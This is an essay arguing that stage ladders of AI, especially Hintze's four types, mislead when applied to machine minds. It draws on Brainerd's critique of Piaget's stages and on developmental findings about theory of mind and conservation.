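# Why Stage Ladders Mislead When We Judge the Mental Capacities of AI

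## The four-type ladder and what it claims

A stage taxonomy, or ladder, of artificial intelligence (AI) puts kinds of machine mind in one fixed order, with each stage including or presupposing the one before. The best-known ladder has four stages: reactive machines, limited memory, theory of mind and self-awareness. Arend Hintze, then an AI researcher at Michigan State University, set it out in 2016 in a short article for the general public, and many introductions to AI still use it. Psychologists have long worked with similar schemes, above all Jean Piaget's stages of children's thinking, and with the tests that go with them. Their experience can help us decide how far to trust the ladder when judging what an AI system can represent about other minds or about itself.

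### Hintze's four types

The article first ran in The Conversation, a news site where academics write for the public. Robohub's *Understanding the four types of AI, from reactive robots to self-aware beings* (2016) is a reprint under the original title. Hintze was responding to a White House report on AI. He complained that it focused on mainstream machine learning and overlooked his own field, which uses simulated evolution to improve AI systems and to study how human intelligence arose.

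In an article that the World Economic Forum retitled *The four types of AI*, Hintze calls Deep Blue the perfect example of a reactive machine. The IBM computer, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in the late 1990s, chose each move by working out possible continuations from the current position. Apart from a rule about repeating moves, it ignored everything earlier in the game. Hintze puts AlphaGo, Google's Go program, in the same class. Such machines respond the same way whenever they meet the same situation, which he considers an advantage in a system that people have to trust.

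His example of limited memory is the self-driving car. The car cannot tell another vehicle's speed and direction from a single observation, so it has to track the vehicle over time. It adds what it observes to a preprogrammed representation of lanes and traffic lights, but keeps these observations only briefly. It does not build up experience from them as a human driver does over years.

Hintze names no machine for the upper two types. A system with theory of mind would represent other agents as having thoughts and emotions that affect what they do, and a self-aware system would represent itself. He calls self-awareness "in a sense, an extension" of theory of mind, and illustrates the step with the difference between wanting an item and knowing that one wants it. He also writes that we assume a driver honking behind us is angry or impatient because that is how we feel when we honk. But if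 we infer other people's feelings from our own, we need some self-knowledge first, which would reverse the order of his top two types.

The basis for dividing the types also changes halfway up the ladder. The first two types differ in whether the past affects the present decision, while the last two differ in what they represent.

### How the ladder spread

By 2021 the business writer Bernard Marr was presenting the four types as "the current system of classification". Pages of this kind are evidence only of what readers learn about AI, since no experiments support them. Coursera, the online course company, credits Hintze on a page whose source note dates from May 2026, and tells learners that only the first two types exist. A table in *What is AI?*, a page from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, gives only the word "Theoretical" in place of examples of the upper two types. The university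 adapted the table from IBM's *Understanding the different types of artificial intelligence*, which was still online in 2026.

The ladder also appears in research papers. Abbas, Seol and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Smart Healthcare*, included "theory of mind" and "self-aware AI" in their search terms and sorted 84 studies of medical AI by type. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) introduces the four types "at the risk of oversimplification", but then relies on them to claim that a theory-of-mind AI, which it treats as not yet realised, would be invaluable in resolving a financial crisis.

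Writers who use the ladder disagree about where to put actual systems. Coursera recommends reactive AI for self-driving cars but, later on the same page, calls them a good example of limited memory. Both Coursera and IBM list Netflix's recommendations as reactive, although they depend on what a customer watched before. IBM classes ChatGPT as limited memory, while Johnson, in *Types of AI with Examples*, written for the software company BMC, says it is "getting closer" to theory of mind because it accepts thanks graciously and appears to commiserate. *Understanding the Four Types of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the certification body IABAC, already lists customer-service chatbots as an application of theory of mind. IBM also maintains that today's generative tools cannot put an essay in context, a claim that any user of a current chatbot can easily disprove.

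### Five claims in one picture

A reader who accepts the ladder accepts several claims together, and each could be false while the others hold:

1. The types come in a fixed order, so that no system reaches a later one without the earlier ones.
2. The abilities that make up a type belong together and arrive together.
3. Each type contains everything in the type before it.
4. A system either has a type's defining capacity or lacks it.
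5. The order matches the one in which human minds develop.

Hintze puts the four types in order. Reactive machines are the most basic, theory of mind belongs to a "more advanced" class, and self-awareness is the "final step". Later writers turned this order into a history. Lenovo's *Understanding the 4 Types of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes each type as a stage in AI's evolution, although Lenovo also advises, in the questions at the end of the page, against reading the types as a progression. TechTarget's *The different types of AI explained* calls the lower types "precursors" of conscious machines. An older list, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, begins the same way as Hintze's. *A Systematic Approach to Artificial Agents* (2009) gives its types as simple reflex agents, agents that keep track of the world, agents with goals, and agents that weigh outcomes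 by their utility. None of these types is defined by understanding other minds, so theory of mind is not the only step an engineer could take after memory.

Hintze implies that each type keeps the abilities of the types below it, since his third class represents other agents as well as the world. Betz, in *7 Types of Artificial Intelligence*, says explicitly that theory-of-mind AI also performs the tasks of limited-memory machines. Chassang, Thomsen and colleagues (2021), who wanted categories that could support risk assessment and law, give the fullest version in *An interdisciplinary conceptual study of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Their table lists nine capabilities, and their self-conscious machine has all nine. By that table, a machine cannot be self-aware unless it also anticipates human emotions and retains data for more than 45 days, and some people with severe amnesia would not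 meet the memory requirement.

Hintze is less committed to unity. He does assign whole machines to types, and he groups three abilities in his description of conscious beings, who are aware of themselves, know about their internal states and can predict the feelings of others. Others add more traits. IBM's self-aware AI has its own emotions, needs and beliefs, while Betz's has human-level intelligence and may escape human control. Nobody in this literature explains why these traits should arrive together, and some researchers have dropped the assumption that they do. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) scores memory and theory of mind on separate dimensions, so a system can rank high on the first and low on the second. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) want a profile across several dimensions, for the practical reason that a swarm of firefighting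 drones and a network that reads medical images have little in common that a single ranking could measure.

Hintze is inconsistent on the fourth claim. He speaks of boundaries and barriers between the types, yet says that self-driving cars do "some of this already", which allows for degrees. Later versions mostly drop the degrees and treat a type as either existing or not. An exception is *Theme Briefing*, a trade publication of October 2024, which places the types on a continuum and suggests that fully autonomous vehicles may need a theory of mind to anticipate other drivers. Self-driving cars, Hintze's standard example of the second type, might therefore need the third. Graded scales such as the "Levels of AGI" drop the yes-or-no question entirely.

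Later writers and readers added the comparison with human development. Hintze borrows a term from psychology and hopes to learn how human intelligence evolved, but he does not discuss children. TCS's *Grappling with AI models* distinguishes the four types by their reproduction of human capabilities, and Johnson lines them up with Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, from survival at the bottom to self-actualization at the top. The idea that machine minds might develop as human minds do is much older than the ladder. Proudfoot (2017) discusses Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. Turing was suggesting one way to build an intelligent machine, and he did not argue that every intelligent machine must develop this way.

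### Theory of mind and the Sally-Anne story

Company pages often reduce theory of mind to recognizing emotions. Psychologists use the term more broadly, for the capacity to represent what others know, believe, want or intend, and to use this to predict or influence what they do. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, report Premack and Woodruff's definition as the ability to impute mental states "to oneself and to others". Hintze's third and fourth types overlap under this definition because it includes one's own mental states.

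The standard test is the false-belief task, which asks whether a subject predicts that someone will act on a belief the subject knows to be false. The falsity is essential. If the other person's belief were true, a child could give the right answer just by reporting how things are. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the method in 1983, and Baron-Cohen and colleagues adapted it for two dolls:

1. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves.
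2. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box.
3. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where she will look for her marble.

A child passes by pointing to the basket. Pointing to the box means the child has answered from their own knowledge rather than Sally's. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning, to check that the child has followed the story. In a second trial, the marble ends up in the experimenter's pocket.

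Every child answered the control questions correctly. Twenty-three of 27 typically developing children, whose average age was about four and a half, passed the belief question on both trials, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome. Sixteen of 20 autistic children failed both times, although the autistic group had a higher average mental age than the group with Down's syndrome. Those who failed pointed to the marble's real location each time, even when it was in the pocket, so they were neither guessing nor favouring one spot. Baron-Cohen and colleagues concluded that these children could not represent the doll's belief.

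Perhaps the belief question was simply harder than the control questions. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a way to check this that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990. In her version, Sally photographs the ball in its first place, Anne moves it, and the child has to say where the ball will be in the picture. The photograph is out of date, as Sally's belief is, but the answer doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. If a child fails only the belief version, the difficulty is with minds in particular, whereas a child who fails both may have trouble with any outdated information.

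### What a language model is

Most recent experiments on theory of mind in AI concern language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. A language model takes in text, split into words and fragments of words, and computes how probable each possible next fragment is. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model turns each fragment into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers, each of which uses information from the rest of the text to change the numbers. These numbers are the model's activations, and they differ with every input. The model's weights, the settings that determine how each layer transforms the numbers, stay the same in ordinary use. Developers set the weights beforehand by training the model, first to predict enormous amounts of text and then to give good answers.

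A language model that has stopped learning fits badly into Hintze's two lower types, reactive machines and limited memory. It produces the same probabilities whenever it receives the same text, as a reactive machine would, but that text usually includes the earlier conversation, so the past does affect the answer. Johnson counts such a model as reactive. Lenovo puts it under limited memory because its training data and the recent conversation both shape what it does.

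Coursera says chatbots are not self-aware because their responses are "just" the statistically most likely output. Producing such output is roughly the task on which training began, but this description doesn't specify what a model computes to do the task well. To continue the Sally-Anne story correctly, a model might keep track of what Sally saw, or it might rely on the many similar stories in its training data. Both methods would produce the word "basket", and any difference between them would be in the model's activations.

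### Self-representation and consciousness

A self-model is a representation a system has of itself (its body, knowledge, behaviour or internal states) that it uses to guide what it does or says. A delivery robot that estimates its remaining charge and turns back in time has a very simple one, but it has no theory of mind and, as far as anyone supposes, no feelings. Hintze asks for much more here. Within two sentences, he moves from machines that represent themselves to machines that have consciousness. Many have followed him. Chassang and colleagues, for example, give "self-aware and sentient" a single row in their table.

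"Consciousness" is ambiguous. Meertens and colleagues cite a distinction the philosopher Ned Block drew in 1995. Phenomenal consciousness is the subjective feel of being in a state, such as the hurting of a pain. Access consciousness is the availability of a state's content for reasoning, speech and action. A self-model may provide access consciousness without phenomenal consciousness, and an animal might feel pain with hardly any conception of itself. Hintze's link has a respectable defence, since higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious only when its owner represents being in it. But these theories have several rivals, and a classification should not assume the link by putting consciousness and self-awareness on one rung.

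Chatbots' statements about themselves do not settle it either. Scientific American's *If a Chatbot Tells You It Is Conscious, Should You Believe It?* reports that dozens of ChatGPT users asked, early in 2025, about a chatbot that claimed to be "waking up". In the spring of 2026, researchers asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash whether it was conscious, and its answer, reproduced in *AI and Consciousness* (2026), began with a flat no. In *ChatGPT believes it is conscious*, Hintze (2023) got round ChatGPT's usual evasions by having it apply the Turing test to itself, and it judged that it had passed. He also considered that there may be distinct types of consciousness, an idea with no obvious place on a ladder with a single top rung.

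The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), asks anyone who thinks language models are conscious to name a feature that these models have and that makes any system with it probably conscious. An experiment on self-models can show that a language model has the proposed feature, but showing that the feature makes consciousness probable requires an argument about consciousness, which no test of self-representation supplies.

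The confusion matters because many people think a being's moral status, meaning that its interests count for their own sake, depends on its capacity to feel. Someone who equates self-awareness with sentience may take a successful test of self-monitoring as evidence that a machine can suffer. The ladder can also lead people to the opposite mistake of reasoning that because theory-of-mind AI does not exist yet, self-aware AI cannot exist either, and so no AI can be harmed. Meertens and colleagues warn that even tentative attributions of consciousness can change how people treat AI systems and how much they rely on them. They cite a survey by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming in which about a third of participants said language models have no experience at all, while those who used the models more were more willing to attribute experience to them.

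## When the order of stages is true by definition

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget held that children's thinking passes through stages in a fixed order, and much of the argument over his claim carries over to the four types of AI. The usual version has four stages, starting with the sensorimotor stage, roughly the first year and a half, when infants know the world by perceiving and acting and come to treat hidden objects as still existing. Preoperational children use words and images, but when someone pours water from a wide glass into a narrow one, they think there is now more water. Concrete-operational children, from about seven, understand that the amount stays the same, which psychologists call conservation. Formal-operational thinkers, from about eleven or twelve, can also reason about purely hypothetical cases. Winstanley (2022), in *Stages in Theory and Experiment*, finds three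 stages in some of Piaget's works and occasionally five or six, although Piaget believed that the divisions were natural and not just convenient.

In *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory*, Brainerd (1978) accepted that these stages describe what children do but denied that they explain it. The journal printed more than two dozen commentaries with the article, and some of them improved on the argument.

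### Description and explanation

Psychologists use the word "stage" in three ways, according to Brainerd. Sometimes it is a metaphor that evokes an image and refers to nothing anyone could measure. More often it is a description: a psychologist takes some behaviour that changes with age and cuts the change into ordered segments. Where to cut is a matter of convenience, so several different sets of stages can describe the same children equally well. The third use is explanatory, and here the theorist has to do three things:

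1. Describe behaviour that changes with age.
2. Name the causes that produce the changes and hold each stage together.
3. Provide a way to measure those causes separately from the behaviour.

Explaining a behaviour by a stage is circular unless the stage can be measured separately from the behaviour. Brainerd imagines a mother who asks why her one-year-old sucks his thumb and is told that he is in Freud's oral stage. If the only sign of that stage is behaviour such as thumb-sucking, she has learned only that he sucks his thumb. "The child does x because it is in stage S" is circular in the same way whenever we use x to identify the stage. Brainerd contrasts this with George Coghill's work on salamander embryos, which bend, coil and finally swim. Coghill tied each stage of movement to events in the nervous system that a biologist can observe without watching the embryo move.

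### Piaget's five criteria

Piaget had no such measurements. He proposed five criteria instead, and thought that if children's development met them, the stages were real even if nobody yet knew their causes. Brainerd answered each one:

| Criterion | What Piaget required | Brainerd's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant sequence | Children everywhere acquire the behaviours of the stages in the same order | The definitions of the behaviours often guarantee the order |
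| Cognitive structure | Each stage has its own mental structures | The structures only redescribe tasks or behaviour, and they are not unique to a stage |
| Integration | Each stage absorbs the one before it | This predicts the same sequences, so the first objection applies again |
| Consolidation | Each stage completes its own abilities and prepares the next | The predictions are unclear, or else they are sequences once more |
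| Equilibration | Each stage is a more stable balance than the last | This predicts spurts and lulls, which researchers had not found |

A problem about a snail shows what Piaget meant by a structure. The snail sits on a strip of card, and both the snail and the card can move towards a line on the table or away from it. One can leave both movements alone (I), reverse the snail's (N), reverse the card's (R), or reverse both (C). Doing any two of these in succession has the same effect as doing one of the four. N followed by R gives C, for example, and N followed by N gives I. Mathematicians call this system the Klein four-group. Piaget reported that children do not solve the problem until adolescence, and he made the group a structure of the formal-operational stage.

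But the same group also describes a much easier problem, in which two rows of counters that can each be stretched or squeezed replace the snail and the card. The four operations combine exactly as before, yet children in elementary school know that stretching a row does not change the number of counters. Thomas Berndt, one of the commentators, replied that a child can get this right by mentally undoing one change, without combining two operations. That defends the stage, but if a child can solve a problem that has the structure without having the structure in mind, then solving such problems is poor evidence that the child has the structure.

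Perret-Clermont (1982) asked in *Continuing commentary*: if the structures only describe tasks, why is a description that is obvious to the psychologist not obvious to a young child? Brainerd answered that a theory has to explain this difference, so the difference cannot also count as proof of one explanation.

He viewed equilibration more favourably. If all the behaviours of a stage appeared in a burst, they would probably have a common cause, as the growth spurt at puberty does. He wrote in the article that development looked gradual, but he was less sure in his reply to the commentators, because steady progress over several years could hide the sudden acquisition of one concept after another.

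### Measurement sequences

The objection to invariant sequence matters most for AI. Brainerd defines a measurement sequence as an order of acquisition in which each item consists of the one before it plus something more. His example is addition and multiplication. If multiplying means adding the same number repeatedly, then anyone who can multiply can add, and a survey of schoolchildren can fill only three of the four cells in this table:

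| | Cannot multiply | Can multiply |
|---|---|---|
| **Can add** | Some children | Some children |
| **Cannot add** | Some children | Empty by definition |

Suppose a tester finds a child who passes a multiplication test but fails an addition test. The tester has to conclude that the first test was too easy or the second too hard, since the definitions rule out anything else. No result can count against the order, so no result can support it. We still need to explain how children learn to multiply, but not why they learn it after addition. The order would hold in every culture, but that would not be evidence about how brains mature.

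The order of many of Piaget's sequences is true by definition. In his account of number, a child first learns to match two rows of objects one to one, and later keeps the match in mind when somebody spreads one row out. The second stage can't come first, because a child who cannot make the match has no match to keep in mind.

Several commentators thought that Brainerd found such sequences too easily. Berndt pointed out that a child could memorise the multiplication tables before learning to add. Joseph Scandura showed that one can find 3 × 2 without adding, by drawing a grid and counting the pairs. He argued that only methods of doing tasks can contain one another, not the tasks themselves. Whether the fourth cell is empty therefore depends on whether "multiply" means repeated addition or just giving the right product. In the looser sense, a computer with a stored table of products can multiply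 without being able to add.

Intuition is also a poor guide to which task contains which. Kurt Fischer reported a study of pretend play in which preschool children managed a story with three independent dolls before they managed one with two.

Ellen Markman described how a factual claim can turn into a definition. Piaget held that conservation requires compensation, the understanding that a glass's narrower width offsets its higher water level. Some children said that the amount stayed the same, but when he asked them to put equal amounts into a wide glass and a narrow one, they filled both to the same height. Piaget called this "pseudoconservation". Once real conservation has to include success at the pouring task, it is true by definition that no child conserves without compensating.

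Leaving such cases aside does not make the remaining sequences easy to test. In his reply, Brainerd pointed out that the share of people who pass a test differs from the share who have the ability. Let h be the share who have it, f the chance that someone without it passes anyway, and m the chance that someone with it fails. Then:

share who pass = h + (1 − h)f − hm

Two equally common abilities can have different pass rates. If half the children have each ability, 60 per cent pass a test with f = 0.2 and m = 0, but only 40 per cent pass a test with f = 0 and m = 0.2. The first ability then seems to come earlier. Brainerd concluded that data of this kind can never establish an order, but that doesn't follow from the formula. If we know that no error rate is above 20 per cent, then in a large sample a gap of more than 20 percentage points cannot come from errors alone. But researchers need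 some idea of the error rates before they can infer an order from pass rates, whether they are testing children or chatbots.

### The four types as a measurement sequence

Hintze called self-awareness "in a sense" an extension of theory of mind. If we take him strictly, a self-aware machine has theory of mind plus something more, so the cell for machines with self-awareness alone is empty by definition. Chassang and colleagues made every step true by definition when they gave their self-conscious machine every capability in their table. The order is then certain, but it provides no information about machines. Engineers cannot use it to decide what to build first, nor can regulators use it to predict what a system without theory of mind will be unable to do.

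Other definitions can just as easily produce the opposite order. Premack and Woodruff define theory of mind to include attributing mental states to oneself. If self-awareness means attributing mental states to oneself, no machine could have theory of mind without self-awareness. Two reasonable definitions therefore guarantee contradictory orders, and no experiment could decide between them.

If instead we define the two abilities separately, the order becomes an empirical claim, which one counterexample can refute. The delivery robot that monitors its own charge is one. Engineers have also built robots that learn models of their own bodies. A defender of the order may reply that this is not *real* self-awareness. That is fair if the defender says in advance what real self-awareness requires, such as representing one's own beliefs and wants, and if the requirements do not include understanding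 others. The robot would then not count as a counterexample, though a system that kept track of its own beliefs but nobody else's would. A defender who adds requirements each time a counterexample turns up is doing what Piaget did with pseudoconservation.

The step from reactive machines to limited memory is also a matter of definition, since a reactive machine is one that does not use past observations. But the definitions do not make memory a part of theory of mind. A program could predict what another agent will do from the present situation and the agent's goal, without any record of the past.

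Deep Blue, Hintze's perfect example of a reactive machine, came close to this. It searched lines of play that included its opponent's replies, and a program that searches this way assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. Deep Blue's moves therefore depended on predicting what another agent would do, given what that agent wanted, which is one use of a theory of mind.

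The resemblance is limited. Programmers had supplied the opponent's goal in advance, and Deep Blue did not represent what Kasparov believed or had failed to notice, so it could not have predicted where Sally would look for her marble. Still, a machine that considers an opponent's replies differs greatly from a thermostat, and the word "reactive" covers both. The label correctly implies that Deep Blue made little use of the past, but it hides the machine's ability to look ahead. Deep Blue had a small part of what defines the ladder's third type and almost nothing of what defines the second.

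The types also invite circular explanations. Suppose a company says that its chatbot misjudges what customers know because it is "only limited-memory AI". If the company classified it that way because it misjudges what people know, the label doesn't explain the error. A real explanation would identify a cause in the system, such as information about the customer never reaching the chatbot, and a way to test for it. AI researchers are better placed than Piaget was to find such explanations, because they can inspect and alter the systems they study.

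### Ranking machines by what they can learn

In *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (American Scientist, 2019), the computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis rank AI machines on the principle that those at a lower level cannot learn functions that those at a higher level can. Thermostats and other basic automation are at level 0 because they learn nothing new. Levels 1 to 4 are rule-based systems, systems that learn from labelled examples, systems that learn without a trainer, and groups of interacting agents. Machines that are creative on their own would be at level 5, and "aspirational" machines at level 6.

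In Denning and Lewis's scheme, Deep Blue is on level 1, where a machine applies rules that people wrote. AlphaGo is on level 3, since they describe it as learning by playing against a copy of itself. Hintze had put both in one class. The two schemes disagree because Denning and Lewis sort machines by learning and Hintze sorts them by memory. A reader can challenge the learning scheme by training a machine on a task that should be beyond its level.

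*An AI Learning Hierarchy*, a later version published in Communications of the ACM, defines the ranking more exactly. One machine outranks another if there are tasks that it can master within a reasonable time and the other cannot. This definition does not yet produce a ladder, because two machines can outrank each other. This happens if one can learn to label photographs but not to play Go, and the other the reverse. For a true order, the higher machine would also have to be able to learn everything the lower one can, and Denning and Lewis do not show that this holds from level to level.

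Their own revisions point to the same difficulty. The later version has eight levels. Generative AI, which includes chatbots, is just below reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, is now classed under reinforcement learning instead of unsupervised learning. ChatGPT is an example of generative AI, but Communications of the ACM mentions that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to finish training it, so it belongs on both levels.

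The top levels do not follow this principle. Both versions end with machines that are self-aware, conscious, compassionate and sentient, and neither names a task that only such machines could learn. The hierarchy works only where someone could run a test. Denning and Lewis also conclude that no existing machine has any intelligence, but a ranking by learning power cannot support that conclusion, and they say that their ranking does not depend on a definition of intelligence.

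### The case for stages that only describe

Some commentators thought that Brainerd asked too much of an explanation. Robert Ennis noted that atoms and genes explained things before anyone could measure them separately. Even "the boss is in a grumpy mood" explains an outburst to some extent, since it suggests that the employee did nothing wrong. Brainerd replied that the scientists who proposed genes and electrons had some idea of what to look for, whereas Piaget's stages were "behaviors with the fine detail erased". The ladder's types differ in whether we know what to look for. An engineer can check whether a car keeps its observations for a few seconds, but would not know how to check whether an AI has its own needs and emotions, as IBM's self-aware type would.

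David Olson defended another kind of explanation, which shows how a particular judgment fits into a whole system of thought, much as a linguist explains a sound by its place in a language. In a 1996 defence of Piaget against ten common criticisms, Orlando Lourenço and Armando Machado similarly argued that he was explaining the form of children's reasoning, and that critics who demanded prior causes had misread him. This is a reasonable defence of Piaget, who at least proposed detailed structures. It does little for the four types, since Hintze's article contains no account of how the abilities within a type work together.

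Winstanley proposes a "fuzzy" concept of stage to reconcile a fixed order of stages with children's uneven performance. The concept is based on a kind of set theory in which things can belong to a set to some degree. A similar change would help with Hintze's self-driving cars, which do "some" of what the second type requires, but not with measurement sequences. If self-awareness includes theory of mind by definition, then partial self-awareness includes at least some theory of mind, and the order is still true only by definition.

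A ladder can also be useful without explaining anything. Piaget compared his stages to the classification of plants and animals, which biologists need before they can study how species arise. Sheldon White argued that some descriptions are better than others, and that a good one brings many scattered observations together. Tracy Kendler added that we can use descriptive stages to make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. If a child is in stage two, we expect that the child was once in stage one and will later reach stage three.

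By these standards the four types are a weak description. A classification has to be applied consistently before it can predict anything, and Coursera put self-driving cars in two different types on one page. The types do give a newcomer some vocabulary, and the contrast between a machine that uses past observations and one that doesn't is worth knowing.

Albert Yonas and Lawrence Carleton suggested that better evidence for stages would be a child advancing on many tasks at about the same age. Even if the order of skills on each task is true by definition, the definitions don't determine when a child will advance, so a single underlying change would be a good explanation for the shared timing. The corresponding evidence for AI would be separately defined abilities that improve together from one system to the next.

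## What studies of children found about order and unity

Psychologists had looked for joint advances of this kind since the 1960s and had mostly failed to find them. In *A Review of Some Piagetian Concepts*, Gelman and Baillargeon (1983) reviewed the results on preoperational and concrete-operational thinking and concluded that there was little evidence for broad stages of the kind Piaget described. The results bear on two of the claims behind the four types of AI, that the stages come in a fixed order and that each stage is unified.

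### Weak links within a stage

Piaget held that the abilities of a stage form a structured whole, or a single organised system, so a child who passes one concrete-operational task should tend to pass the others. Most researchers who gave the same children a range of these tasks found only weak correlations between them. Tuddenham, for example, compared children's ability to arrange objects in order with their ability to infer that if A is longer than B and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and it was not statistically significant.

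Tasks that look nearly the same can differ greatly in difficulty. Dimitrovsky and Almy tested 408 children, of whom 134 could arrange objects in order but only 41 could restore the order after seeing the objects mixed up.

Piaget made a more specific claim about number, that children build the concept out of two other abilities, sorting things into classes and arranging them in order. To test the first, an experimenter shows a child six roses and four tulips and asks whether there are more roses or more flowers. Preschool children nearly always answer "roses". Children master this problem, which psychologists call class inclusion, only at nine or ten. Yet most know by six or seven that spreading out a row of counters leaves their number unchanged. By these tests, children acquire the concept of number about three years before one of the abilities it is supposedly built from.

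Hamel did find correlations of 0.50 to 0.80 among several tests of number, but class inclusion did not correlate significantly with any of them. Gelman and Baillargeon took such results as a reason to describe development separately for each domain, such as number or cause and effect.

In a stricter test, Osherson used a formal version of Piaget's logic to predict which problems a child should pass, given the problems the child had already passed or failed. One set of problems was about lengths and the other about classes, and both were supposed to draw on the same logic. Children did about equally well on the two sets, but their errors formed different patterns. Equal scores are therefore poor evidence that two tasks depend on the same ability.

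### Testing an order child by child

Tomlinson-Keasey and colleagues followed the same children over time, which allowed them to see what each child learned first. Gelman and Baillargeon report the results for class inclusion and conservation of amount:

| What the child mastered first | Number of children |
|---|---|
| Class inclusion | 13 |
| Conservation of amount | 12 |
| Neither: both at the same time | 13 |

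About a third of the children acquired class inclusion first (first row) and about a third acquired conservation first (second row), so neither ability always comes first. A researcher who compared only the whole group's pass rates could have missed this. The two tasks would have seemed about equally hard, suggesting that children acquire both abilities together, although 25 of the 38 children acquired them at different times.

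Testing errors might account for some of these cases. But class inclusion could always come first only if errors had put at least 12 children in the wrong row. The possibility that the abilities arrive together is harder to rule out, because random errors would then misplace about as many children in one direction as in the other, and 13 and 12 are nearly equal. The study is therefore better evidence against a fixed order than against a common cause. The case against a common cause depends more on the weak correlations and the gaps of several years between tasks.

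A group can also show an order that few of its members follow. Kofsky gave children classification tasks and ranked the tasks by difficulty, but only 27 per cent of the children had results that fitted the ranking. The rest failed some easier task while passing a harder one. Hooper and colleagues later found the same overall ranking and concluded that about four separate factors contribute to children's ability to classify.

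Some children will fit a ranking by luck. Suppose that 80, 60 and 40 per cent of children pass three completely unrelated tasks. A child fits the ranking by passing none of them, only the easiest, the easiest two, or all three:

0.048 + 0.192 + 0.288 + 0.192 = 0.72

So 72 per cent of the children would fit the "sequence" even though the tasks were unrelated. With more tasks, fewer would fit by chance. Anyone who claims that children, machines or any other kind of mind acquire abilities in a particular order should first work out how good a fit chance would produce.

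### How the task changes the age

All these studies compare tasks, and psychologists can often change the age at which children succeed by changing the task. Piaget and his colleague Bärbel Inhelder showed children a model of three mountains and asked how it would look to a doll on another side. Children under six tended to choose their own view, which Piaget and Inhelder took as a sign that the children could not imagine any other. Borke repeated the experiment but let the children answer by turning a copy of the model. With the mountains, three-year-olds were right 42 per cent of the time and four-year-olds 67 per cent. When she replaced the mountains with familiar toys, such as a sailboat on a lake, both groups did much better.

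Wording also affects how children do on conservation problems. Markman gave two groups of four- and five-year-olds the standard problem with the same two rows of objects, but called the objects in each row "soldiers" or "trees" for one group and "an army" or "a forest" for the other. Children who heard the collective words answered an average of 3.2 out of four questions correctly, while children who heard the usual words did poorly.

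In the usual number conservation task, an adult asks a child whether two rows have the same number of objects, deliberately rearranges one row, and asks again. The child may reasonably suppose that the adult wants a different answer. In the mid-1970s, James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson had a "naughty" teddy bear disturb the row as if by accident, and many more children said that the number was still the same.

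Gelman (1978), in *Cognitive Development*, objected to treating a single task as the test of a capacity, so that a child who passes is said to have the capacity and a child who fails is said to lack it. In her experiments, someone secretly altered a small set of objects. Children between two and a half and five said that an object must have been added or taken away if the number had changed, but treated a longer row or a new colour as irrelevant to number. This showed an understanding of number that the standard task had not revealed.

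This understanding, however, seemed to extend only to sets of about two to five objects. Child-friendly tasks can also mislead. Hunt showed that an earlier finding of conservation in two-year-olds depended heavily on what the experimenter expected. The experimenter who had heard that two-year-olds would do well came closest to reproducing it. Gelman and Baillargeon wrote that children show competence in understanding causes earlier than had been thought, but certainly not full competence.

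If how well children do on tests of two abilities depends this much on the choice of tasks, a claim that one ability comes before the other needs support from several tasks for each. Charts that show AI systems as having one mental capacity but lacking the next need the same support.

### Several strategies at once

Stage theories usually describe a child as thinking about a problem in one way until a better way replaces it. Robert Siegler found that children use several ways during the same period. For about 15 years, researchers had believed that six- and seven-year-olds add by counting up from the larger number, so that a child would solve 3 + 6 by thinking "6, 7, 8, 9". They believed this because children take longer to answer as the smaller number increases, as they would if they were counting it out.

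Siegler, in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, obtained the same result when he averaged the times over all problems. But he also asked the children how they had found each answer. They described five strategies, including counting from one and remembering the sum, and most children used at least three. They counted up from the larger number on only 36 per cent of problems. On those problems, the size of the smaller number explained 86 per cent of the variation in solution times. On the others, it always explained less than 40 per cent, which suggests that the children had described their methods accurately. The averaged times fit a child who always used one method, although most of the children switched between several.

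Siegler compares these strategies to overlapping waves because each becomes more common and then less common while others are still in use. *Microgenetic patterns of children's multiplication learning* (2012) confirmed the pattern statistically in 98 children who took a multiplication test once a week for eight weeks. The type of problem also affects which strategy children use. Siegler and Eric Jenkins gave young children sums such as 24 + 3, which are tedious to solve by counting from one. Within two sessions, the share of counting solutions that started from the larger number rose from 15 to 65 per cent.

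If a child counts up from the larger number on a third of problems, we learn more by asking how often and on which problems the child uses that strategy than by asking whether the child "has" it.

### An order that differs between cultures

Research on theory of mind began with a single milestone, the false-belief task, and later produced a sequence. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a scale that Henry Wellman and David Liu published in 2004. In North America and Europe, preschool children usually find its five tasks harder in this order:

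1. Diverse desires: people can want different things.
2. Diverse beliefs: people can believe different things about the same situation.
3. Knowledge access: a person may not know something.
4. False belief: a person may believe something untrue.
5. Hidden emotion: a person may feel one thing and show another.

In China, the second and third steps are reversed, so children understand that people can lack knowledge before they understand that opinions differ. *Scaling of Theory-of-Mind Understandings in Chinese Children* compared 140 children in Beijing with 135 English-speaking children in the United States and Australia, and found that the two sequences had much in common but also showed cultural differences. *Culture and the sequence of steps in theory of mind development* found the Chinese order in Iran too, although Iranian children mastered the scale as a whole at about the same rate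 as Australian children.

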